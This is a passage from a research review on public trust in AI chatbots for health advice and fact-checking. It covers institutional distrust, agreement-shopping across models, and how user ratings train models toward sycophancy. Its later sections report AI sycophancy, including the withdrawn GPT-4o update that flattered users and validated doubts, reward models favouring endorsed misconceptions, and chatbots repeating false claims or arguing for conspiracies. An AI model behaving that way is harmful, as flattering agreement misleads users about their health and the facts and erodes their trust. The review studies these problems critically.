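Uniqueness neglect, the worry that AI will overlook what is distinctive about a person's case, is a reason to reject AI that is unrelated to distrust of institutions. It could even make people who distrust an institution less willing to turn to AI instead. A woman whose doctor dismissed her symptoms may expect a machine to be worse, or she may prefer a chatbot that lets her describe them for as long as she likes.

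### How a doctor's use of AI affects trust in the doctor

Distrust can also travel from the AI to the person using it. In June 2024, Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, described the same "Doctor M", of average experience and expertise, to 1,762 US adults recruited through Prolific. They randomly varied what participants learned about the doctor's use of AI "such as ChatGPT", then asked how likely they would be to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

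- 0.63 if the doctor did not use AI at all
- 0.50 if the description did not mention AI
- 0.34 if the doctor used AI to a moderate extent
- 0.30 if the doctor used it extensively

Participants also trusted the doctor less, both as a person and as a professional. Chen and Cui's main analysis combines the first two groups and compares them with the last two, which gives a drop of about 0.25. Part of that drop occurs because a doctor who renounces AI reassures participants. Still, a single sentence mentioning moderate use had a large effect, lowering the average by 0.16 compared with saying nothing.

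Chen and Cui found no difference by party, though they had expected Republicans to react more strongly. Among Republicans, the average fell from 0.56 without AI to 0.32 with it. The effect was also similar across age, gender and education, but it was smaller among people who often used AI themselves.

Trust in the doctor as a professional accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in willingness to seek help, and trust in the doctor as a person for a little under half. These shares come from separate analyses and overlap. Participants seem to have doubted the doctor's competence somewhat more than the doctor's character. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* suggests that patients may take a provider's use of AI as a sign of too little expertise or effort, which might explain this doubt. But participants reported their trust and their intentions in the same questionnaire,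 so the analysis can't establish that one caused the other.

Chen and Cui's experiment suggests that hospitals can make patients warier of their doctors by adding AI. It does not test whether distrust of doctors extends to AI, because Chen and Cui did not measure whether participants distrusted doctors beforehand, and political party can't substitute for that measure.

It also leaves open what people think of AI used instead of a doctor. A patient may object to paying a doctor to type symptoms into ChatGPT because the patient could do that for free. Most people do prefer a human expert to AI alone. In a 2024 survey of 10,035 US adults, only 15% trusted AI to diagnose a health problem at least as much as a human expert, according to The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds*. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health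 Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, found that 13,806 patients in 43 countries generally preferred doctors to lead decisions. But they surveyed only hospital patients, and the 15% in the US survey could include many of the people who would use AI instead of a doctor.

### Evidence from other countries

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of people surveyed across 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), concludes that institutional factors are the strongest drivers of this trust. In a statistical model comparing four possible influences, institutional factors had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks.

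This is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks, because the institutional measure is mostly about AI. It combines confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI in the public interest with beliefs about whether AI regulation is adequate. One of its statements is that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI". Someone who agrees has already expressed something close to trust in AI, whatever they think of their government.

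The model also pools people from all 47 countries. Residents of China, India and Nigeria tend to trust AI more and to have more confidence in technology companies than residents of the US or New Zealand. Such differences between countries could produce a strong link between trust in institutions and trust in AI even if, within each country, people who trusted institutions trusted AI no more than other people did.

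Flanders and Nungsari (2026) avoid both problems in *Conditional Values*. They used World Values Survey data from 33,803 people in 24 countries who judged whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Their measure of confidence in institutions covers competence, integrity, corruption and fair elections, without mentioning AI, and they compared each person with others in the same country.

In two groups of countries, together covering 20 of the 24, people with more confidence in institutions judged AI more favourably. But optimism about science and technology was a much more consistent predictor, and some results for particular institutions showed the opposite relationship. In a predictive model that accounted for other answers, confidence in the government could shift the prediction towards an unfavourable view of AI.

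Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, leaving out their views of AI. The group with the largest share favourable to AI (62%) was secular, liberal about private life and less confident than average in institutions and the media. In the group they call "institution-trusting civic joiners", 56% were favourable. The groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in views of AI, so a person's group is a poor guide to their view, but the comparison does show that people can welcome AI without much faith in institutions.

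Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, and others because they hope it will replace institutions that have failed them. The survey had no question about whether respondents wanted AI to replace anyone, so its results can't distinguish between these two reasons.

Older results are mixed as well. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, cites research in Taiwan that linked low trust in government and business to low trust in AI. But *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that in 2018, Americans' trust in governments, companies and other organisations to develop AI did not predict whether they supported developing it. Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had linked this kind of trust to support for the technology.

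### Distrust of AI companies

People who consult a chatbot instead of a hospital are relying on a company, and many Americans distrust AI companies. In a June 2026 CNN poll, 69% of respondents trusted them only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users (ABC News, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026).

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May survey in which the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whether various people and organisations could be trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who said yes minus the share who said no, was −1 for hospitals and other healthcare providers, −14 for AI companies, −18 for large technology companies and −28 for the federal government. Only 12% of respondents agreed that the leaders of AI companies were generally credible and trustworthy.

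The average American, then, should find a hospital's name on an AI tool more reassuring than an AI company's. But the averages don't show how people who distrust hospitals rank the two.

Many people have no opinion of AI companies. In March and April 2026, 44% of US adults had no view on whether to trust OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and 73% had none on Anthropic. Someone with strong feelings about doctors may never have thought about who built the chatbot. People could form opinions quickly after a scandal or a lawsuit. Trust in most of the leading AI brands fell over the previous year.

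In Morning Consult's tracking, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, even though average trust in AI brands declined after October 2025. Some people evidently use a chatbot without trusting the company that makes it, so distrust of AI companies may reduce reliance less than one would expect from the polls.

### Whether it matters who runs the AI

These results and the evidence for substitution may both be right if people's distrust of an AI depends on whether they distrust whoever seems to run it. People who distrust a hospital would then distrust its AI tool, but they would not distrust an outside chatbot unless they also came to distrust its maker.

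Patients do consider who is behind medical AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a UK interview study about AI in childbirth, found that participants associated university researchers with the public good and private companies with profit. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* quotes a retired focus group member who trusted the National Health Service, was unsure about the government, and "certainly wouldn't trust these great big corporations". These participants judged the operators by their motives, much as the man with chest pain judges doctors.

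The choices in Robertson and colleagues' experiment also fit this explanation. Med-X ran on a proprietary system, and trust in AI companies predicted who chose it, while trust in hospitals did not. But the respondent's own doctor offered the referral, so Med-X was not entirely outside the medical system. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, skeptics rated the AI nurse more highly, which fits the explanation only if they did not think a hospital ran it.

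*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports the closest test, a Chinese survey of 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT, an American one, on five-point scales for cognitive trust (whether the model seemed competent and reliable) and affective trust (whether it seemed understanding and supportive). The survey also measured their trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI. The table compares participants one standard deviation below and above the average for trust in government.

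| Rating | Low trust in government | High trust in government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT was larger among people who trusted the government, as the operator explanation predicts. Participants with little trust in the government rated the two models about equally.

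People who distrusted the Chinese government also trusted ChatGPT, which the government doesn't run, slightly less than other participants did. This gap was about half as large as the gap for DeepSeek in cognitive trust (0.24 versus 0.45) and about 30% as large in affective trust (0.14 versus 0.48). DeepSeek's operator could explain only the remaining difference.

Even that remainder may have other causes, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in their answers, their style and how easily people in China can reach them. The participants were young, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a model or to a level of trust in government.

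These studies therefore directly support two narrow claims. US adults who trust the health system are more likely to trust its use of AI, and Chinese users who trust their government favor a domestic model more than other Chinese users do. It is only an inference that distrustful patients would follow an outside chatbot's advice more readily than identical advice from a hospital's chatbot. All of these studies measured attitudes or hypothetical choices, not reliance.

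Many real products also don't have a single operator. *When trust does not translate into service preference* examines a Chinese public hospital whose patient services run on DeepSeek. A patient there could think the AI belongs to the hospital, DeepSeek or the state, and might change their mind after reading one line of small print.

### People who distrust everyone

Some people may be distrustful in general. They would give low ratings to their hospital, its AI, ChatGPT and the company that makes it, even if none of these judgements influenced the others. In a survey, distrust of institutions would then correlate with distrust of AI, and a researcher could mistake a personality trait for distrust spreading from institutions to AI.

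A modest trait would be enough to produce this result. Suppose trust in hospitals and trust in AI correlate at 0.30, and each correlates at 0.50 with a person's general tendency to trust. The correlation left between hospitals and AI among people with the same general trust is:

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.07

Almost all of the apparent spillover would have disappeared. A habit of choosing low numbers on every scale can have the same effect.

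General distrust could explain why Chinese users who distrusted their government also gave ChatGPT lower ratings. It may also help explain age differences in trust in AI in the US. Laughlin reports that Generation Z trusts AI brands less than any other generation does, but that it also trusts consumer brands in general less.

A general tendency to distrust doesn't fully explain the results, though, because DeepSeek's ratings varied more with trust in government than ChatGPT's did. A person who distrusted everyone equally would have no reason to distrust DeepSeek more than ChatGPT. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) cites work by Montag and colleagues suggesting that trust in humans and trust in AI may not be directly linked.

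Distrust also changes when the people in charge change. The ABC News report compares two Pew polls on whether the US government will regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. If distrust were a fixed trait, it would not have moved in opposite directions in the two parties.

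### An experiment that varies only the operator

To test the operator explanation, a researcher could give everyone the same chatbot, with the same answers, and randomly vary who seems to run it. One group would see the name of their local hospital, another the name of an AI company, and a third no name. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) similarly compares a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, and predicts that users who trust the university more will favour its chatbot more strongly. But those are two different products, so something other than the operator could affect how much people trust them.

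The researcher would measure distrust and reliance as in the proposed experiment on substitution, but would also ask participants beforehand how much they trust AI companies and several unrelated organisations, such as banks and airlines. The ratings of the unrelated organisations would measure general distrust.

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens to reliance as distrust of hospitals rises:

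| Explanation | Reliance on the hospital's chatbot | Reliance on the company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust follows the operator | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| People substitute any machine for doctors | Rises | Rises |
| Some people distrust everyone | Falls | Falls by about as much |

Most people trust hospitals more than AI companies, so they might rely more on the hospital's chatbot on average even if the operator explanation were correct. The test is whether the effect of distrust differs between the two names. If distrust of hospitals correlated at −0.20 with reliance on the hospital's chatbot and had no correlation with reliance on the company's, the researcher would need about 385 people per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

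A hospital's name may also suggest medical expertise. To keep that from affecting the results, the researcher should tell all participants the chatbot's accuracy on the same independent test. At the end, the researcher should ask participants who they thought ran the chatbot, because people who never noticed the name can't have reacted to it.

A further random split would test whether an outside chatbot loses its advantage once people distrust its maker. Half of the participants using the company's chatbot would learn that the company earns money from drug advertisers. If the operator explanation is correct, this should reduce reliance most among people who distrust doctors' financial motives, since the company would seem to share those motives.

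## Testing whether distrustful people seek out AI that agrees with them

Distrustful people could shop for agreement in three ways, and researchers need different data to detect each one.

| Behaviour | Data that would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a product for its slant | Choices between products by people whose distrust and beliefs are known | Habit, price, or a chatbot built into an app they already use |
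| Switching after an unwelcome answer | One person's questions to several products, in order | Wanting a second opinion |
| Rewording a prompt until the answer changes | Whole conversations, including abandoned ones | Clarifying the question or adding a relevant fact |

The other explanations are hard to rule out. When the man with chest pain mentions his spicy dinner, he may be steering the chatbot towards a diagnosis of heartburn or giving it a detail any doctor would want.

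### Picking a chatbot for its slant

The largest dataset on product choice comes from the social network X, where users can reply to a post and ask a chatbot whether it is true. They can ask Grok, which is built into X and has a reputation for being "anti-woke", or Perplexity, a rival with its own account. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed more than 1.5 million of these requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity.

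Both chatbots were available on X, so the politics of X's users alone can't explain the contrast. But Republicans may prefer Grok without expecting it to agree with them, for example because they like the owner of the company that makes it. The researchers compared users by party and did not measure distrust. Party is a poor substitute for distrust, since the party that rates the CDC higher has changed within a few years.

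Another result fits less well with the idea that people seek out AI that agrees with them. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts written by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Republicans who wanted to hear that their own side was right were therefore asking about the posts least likely to get that answer.

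People who choose an AI for its political slant are not guaranteed one that agrees with them. According to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*, Grok's answers on contested claims closely resembled those of other models. It accepted human-caused climate change, rejected creationism and rated as false the claim that Donald Trump is truthful.

An AI's name affects how people react to its fact-checks. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that responses to Grok's fact-checks differed by party when participants knew that Grok had written them, while responses to Perplexity's did not.

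He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let people choose between two slanted chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers instructed each chatbot to reflect its side's principles. In one experiment, 293 US adults saw a list of example outlets for each chatbot and picked one of the chatbots to check eight political headlines.

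Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) picked the left-leaning chatbot, while most conservatives (64%) picked the right-leaning one. Moderates are a useful baseline because they had no side to favour. About 25% of them picked the right-leaning chatbot, so conservatives were about 40 percentage points more likely to do so. Liberals were only 13 points more likely than moderates to pick the left-leaning one, though their share could not have gone much higher. Participants had no neutral option, and they may have picked the outlets they knew best.

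Participants took verdicts from the chatbot they had picked into account, even when those verdicts were unwelcome. They rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after asking the chatbot about it. When the chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.85 points on average, although it fell less for headlines that suited the participant's politics. In a separate experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and a chatbot's perceived politics made little difference to how much they changed their ratings.

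Participants lost little accuracy by making this choice, because both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true. A slanted chatbot without that requirement could do more harm. Trust in a chatbot fell by about one point when it wrongly called a true headline false.

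He and colleagues measured ideology, not distrust, but they cite an earlier experiment by Horne that measured trust in news organisations. Among people with low trust, warning labels on news worked better when they came from an AI than from other sources. This looks more like people replacing sources they distrust with AI than seeking out AI that agrees with them, since a warning label contradicts a headline instead of confirming it.

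### Rating a chatbot that gives both sides

People who believe conspiracy theories are closer to the distrustful people this question is about, because such theories usually accuse powerful institutions of lying. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested how conspiracy believers respond to a chatbot that presents opposing views. Participants in the first study came from a US panel.

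Infobot was a menu-based chatbot, not a language model. It offered eight headlines about climate change, four with mainstream views and four with "alternative" ones. Two of the alternative articles described a secret plot, and the other two argued against climate alarm. Participants clicked on headlines to read summaries and had to read at least four.

The first study compared 84 people who strongly believed in conspiracy theories in general with 93 who did not. The second compared 23 strong believers in climate conspiracy theories with 35 people who rejected them. Believers rated the chatbot more highly on every measure, though the researchers had predicted before the first study that they would trust it less.

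| Average rating (1 to 7) | Study 1, high belief | Study 1, low belief | Study 2, high belief | Study 2, low belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.48 | 4.39 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Attitude towards it | 5.98 | 4.55 | 6.25 | 5.19 |
| Intention to use one like it | 5.86 | 4.05 | 6.09 | 4.91 |

The second study was small, but its one-point gap in trust is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.5). Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers think mainstream media leave out their views and therefore welcome a source that includes them.

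Their design can't confirm this, because everyone used the same chatbot. If some participants had seen only mainstream headlines, the researchers could have checked whether believers liked the mixture or just the chatbot. Age may also have contributed to the first study's result, since nearly half of the low-belief group were over 55, compared with about a tenth of the high-belief group. Age can't explain the second study's result, because the believers in that study were slightly older. In either study, people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements could also have scored higher on both measures.

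People may like a chatbot that includes their view without seeking one that offers nothing else. Infobot could have been used to tell these apart, because participants had to read four articles and exactly four were alternative, so anyone who wanted only agreement could have opened those and stopped. In the first study, 55% of the articles that believers opened were mainstream, compared with 57% in the low-belief group. But these believers accepted human-caused global warming about as much as the other participants did, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted their views.

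The second study recruited the right people for this test, but a fault in the survey prevented the researchers from reporting what each group read. They give totals of 305 alternative and 252 mainstream articles, but these can't replace the missing figures. The 557 articles must include some opened by people outside the two groups, because the 58 participants in those groups could have opened at most 464.

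Reading times from the first study are also ambiguous. Believers spent less time than the low-belief group on three of the four mainstream articles, in one case 13 seconds compared with 30. But they also spent less time on one of the alternative articles (18 seconds compared with 34), so the differences may partly reflect faster or less careful reading in general.

One objection to Infobot is that showing four headlines on each side could create false balance, leading an undecided reader to think that scientists are evenly split on climate change. Dubey accepted this objection in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026), saying that "'balance' on issues like climate change is not a neutral act in itself". Dubey still thinks that tools that feel balanced may offer the best chance of reaching people across ideological divides.

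The studies can't show which consideration matters more, because the researchers did not measure changes in anyone's beliefs about the climate. They also did not test a chatbot that presents the alternative view and then explains what is wrong with it. If believers trusted that chatbot as much as Infobot, false balance would be unnecessary.

### Wanting the same reasons or the same conclusion

An advisor can share a person's values but disagree with them about what to do. Park and colleagues separated these two kinds of agreement in their study of moral dilemmas. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the answers to work out which option best fit each person's values in eight dilemmas.

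One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a parent who put family first, the three advisors argued as follows:

- The first recommended keeping the family time, because being present is how parents care for their children.
- The second also recommended keeping the family time, but because turning down this job left the parent free for a bigger offer later.
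- The third recommended the promotion, because the extra money would help care for the children.

People chose the advisor that shared only their values 40% of the time, the one that shared both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. These preferences are modest. The chosen advisor's reasons matched people's values in 71% of choices, and its decision matched theirs in 60%, compared with 67% for each if they had chosen at random.

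Even the apparent preference for disagreement may not be real, because the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. A parent who put family first might have wanted the promotion all along to support the children, in which case the third advisor agreed with that parent about everything. Participants also saw all three answers side by side, which may make an unexpected argument more appealing. Someone who consults a chatbot sees one answer and can stop there if they like it.

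Participants no longer preferred an advisor that disagreed with their decision when they chose advisors for new tasks, such as handling a conflict, drafting a message or screening job candidates. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their values to the one that also shared their decision. People may accept disagreement more easily when they can ignore the advice. But participants chose these advisors without seeing what the advisors would recommend, which could also explain the shift.

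An exploratory result suggests that people also respond to unwelcome advice by no longer asking for it. When choosing whom to consult on the new tasks, the third of participants with the clearest priorities between competing values chose no advisor 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the least clear priorities. Park and colleagues did not measure distrust, so whether it has a similar effect is unknown.

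### Switching after an unwelcome answer

None of these studies followed people from one chatbot to another. The closest evidence again comes from X, where Bobek and colleagues analysed 169,137 prompts to Grok and its replies (*Asking Grok*, 2026). Most users had asked it only once. Repeatedly asking Grok until it agrees therefore seems uncommon on X, but the researchers couldn't see whether users who disliked a reply turned to another app.

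Requests on X are also public, and some users ask Grok about a post to mock the person who wrote it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. The model labelled 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Even when a request is sincere, it is rarely clear which answer the user hoped for. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts to be true, but someone who asks "is this true?" may be hoping for either answer.

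Wack and Warren estimate how often switching to another AI would get people the answer they want. They gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. When it reached a verdict, it contradicted 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" ones. Someone who believes a post that Grok rates false therefore has about a one in five chance of getting the opposite answer from Perplexity, if it reaches a verdict.

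To test whether people switch chatbots to find one that agrees with them, a researcher could randomly vary whether the first chatbot agrees with a belief that participants stated earlier, and then let them consult a second one. Suppose 30% consult the second chatbot after the first agrees with them, and 50% after it disagrees. The 30% could be routine checking, while the extra 20 percentage points would be due to disagreement. If distrust encourages people to seek agreement, this gap should be wider among those who distrust doctors or officials. A researcher who compared only how often each group consults a second chatbot could mistake careful checking for seeking agreement.

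### Whether agreeable answers are available

People can choose a chatbot that agrees with them only if one exists. In late 2024, such chatbots were easy to find on some subjects. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots from that period about nine conspiracy theories. Most usually countered the theories with facts, but a "Fun Mode" version of Grok often treated both sides as equally credible and directed users to websites that promote theories about the 9/11 attacks. All seven treated alternative accounts of President Kennedy's assassination as possible.

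Products still differed widely a year later. Euronews (2025) reported an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The share of answers that repeated false claims ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Pi, a smaller competitor. Some of the prompts were written to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

Newer models still give some agreeable answers. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested the six most used chatbots in the US on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

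These two results don't show that chatbots improved between January and July, because the claims and the products were different. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph. A reader looking for confirmation could easily stop before then. The AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots, and those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

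Both audits concern news and propaganda, so their rates may not apply to beliefs about doctors or vaccines. NPR cites research suggesting that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If so, people looking for an AI that agrees with them would find one more easily for a rumour from last week than for a medical myth that scientists have refuted for decades. The rates may also change between model versions, partly because developers train models on the answers that users prefer.

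FitzGerald and colleagues found that phrasing a question as if a conspiracy theory were true did not help get a chatbot to agree with it. Chatbots countered the theories in 78% of answers to leading questions, such as why the CIA killed Kennedy, and in 73% of answers to neutral ones. The researchers did not test follow-up questions, which a determined believer would probably ask.

A subtler error in the question may work better. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports. Many answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly but became much less reliable when a question's premise was slightly wrong, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. If this is also true of medical questions, the man with chest pain might get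 the answer he wants by misremembering when the pain started.

The kind of follow-up also affects the answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. Someone who instead asks for the best case for a belief may get a persuasive one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a model instructed to argue for conspiracy theories increased people's belief in them, although AI conversations designed to correct such beliefs can reduce them. Audits that use single, ordinary questions therefore probably underestimate how much agreement a determined user could get.

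### How much agreement is worth after asking several models

Suppose each model agrees with 90% of true beliefs and 20% of false ones. A woman thinks there is a 50% chance that another country has withdrawn a vaccine because it was dangerous. She asks one model, and it agrees. Agreement is 4.5 times as likely if the belief is true (0.9 / 0.2), so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%.

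Now suppose she plans to ask up to four models and will stop when one agrees. If their errors are independent, the probability that she finds at least one that agrees is:

- If the belief is false: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59
- If the belief is true: 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999

She is only 1.7 times as likely to find agreement this way if the belief is true as if it is false, so finding it should raise her probability that the belief is true from 50% to 63%. The more models she is willing to ask, the weaker the evidence from finding one that agrees.

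| Models she is willing to ask | Chance of any agreement if false | Chance of any agreement if true | Factor for the odds | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.59 | Nearly 1 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.89 | Nearly 1 | 1.1 | 53% |

Asking several models is a mistake only if she ignores the ones that disagreed. If three models disagree and the fourth agrees, each disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.125 (0.1 / 0.8) and the agreement multiplies them by 4.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 0.009, which leaves a probability below 1%. If she remembers only the last answer, she will think it is 82%.

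In practice, models may make the same errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and they search the same web. If all four models always gave the same answer, the probability that at least one would agree with a false belief would fall from 0.59 to 0.2, because someone whom the first model contradicted would get the same reply from the rest. Shared errors therefore make it harder to shop for agreement, but they also make honest checking less useful, since four models that always agree provide no more evidence than one.

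The table shows both effects. In the middle row, the four models all give the same answer on a random half of the questions and answer the other half independently.

| How the four models err | Factor if at least one agrees | Factor if all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.7 | 410 |
| Together on half of questions | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Always together | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Unanimous agreement loses most of its value as evidence even when models share only some of their errors. A careful person who treats four agreeing models as independent would multiply the odds by 410, when the correct factor might be 7.7.

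How often two models agree doesn't show how many errors they share. If half of the beliefs in the example were true and the models erred independently, a second model would confirm 77% of the first one's "true" verdicts and 72% of its "false" ones. In Wack and Warren's sample, Perplexity confirmed 84% and 80% of Grok's, respectively. Shared errors could explain these higher rates, but so could independent errors by models more accurate than those in the example. An auditor would need to test both models on claims known to be false. If each model independently accepted 20% of these claims, both would accept only 4% of them. A higher rate would indicate that the models share errors.

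## Estimating how far distrustful users push models toward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to earlier answers. If distrustful people reward agreement more than others do, their reactions could make a chatbot more agreeable, possibly for all its users. No study has measured this effect, but researchers have tested many of the steps that would lead to it.

### How approval reaches a model

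Suppose the man with chest pain sees two answers, one suggesting heartburn and the other telling him to go to hospital, and he picks heartburn. His choice could influence later versions of the chatbot in four steps:

1. The developer collects many such choices. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and users click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down".
2. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them.
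3. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The developer tries the new version on a small share of users. If they rate it well and keep using it, the developer is more likely to release it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that this process can favour agreement over truth. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared and used a language model to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters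 also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters were judging other people's misconceptions, and someone who holds the belief and suspects that the correction comes from a dishonest profession might choose differently.

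Developers also use language models as judges, so a chatbot can learn to agree without any user rewarding it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained small models on instructions that emphasised each of 20 values, and others on instructions that favoured the opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the second. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

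### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

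OpenAI then released the update because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Most of the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

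This is good evidence that ratings and trials can fail to screen out a sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. The company did not say which users had rewarded agreement, so there is no way to tell from this episode whether distrustful people contributed more than others.

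### What agreement does to users

The evidence suggests that users tend to like sycophancy, so their ratings may not discourage it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts with other people, in which 2,405 US adults took part. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much endorsement changed their answers on seven-point scales.

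| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Intention to return to the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

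Participants in the live chat also had more trust in the endorsing chatbot's ability and integrity. The effects may look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers compared the endorsing chatbot with one that disapproved of the participant's behaviour and did not include a neutral one. They measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did.

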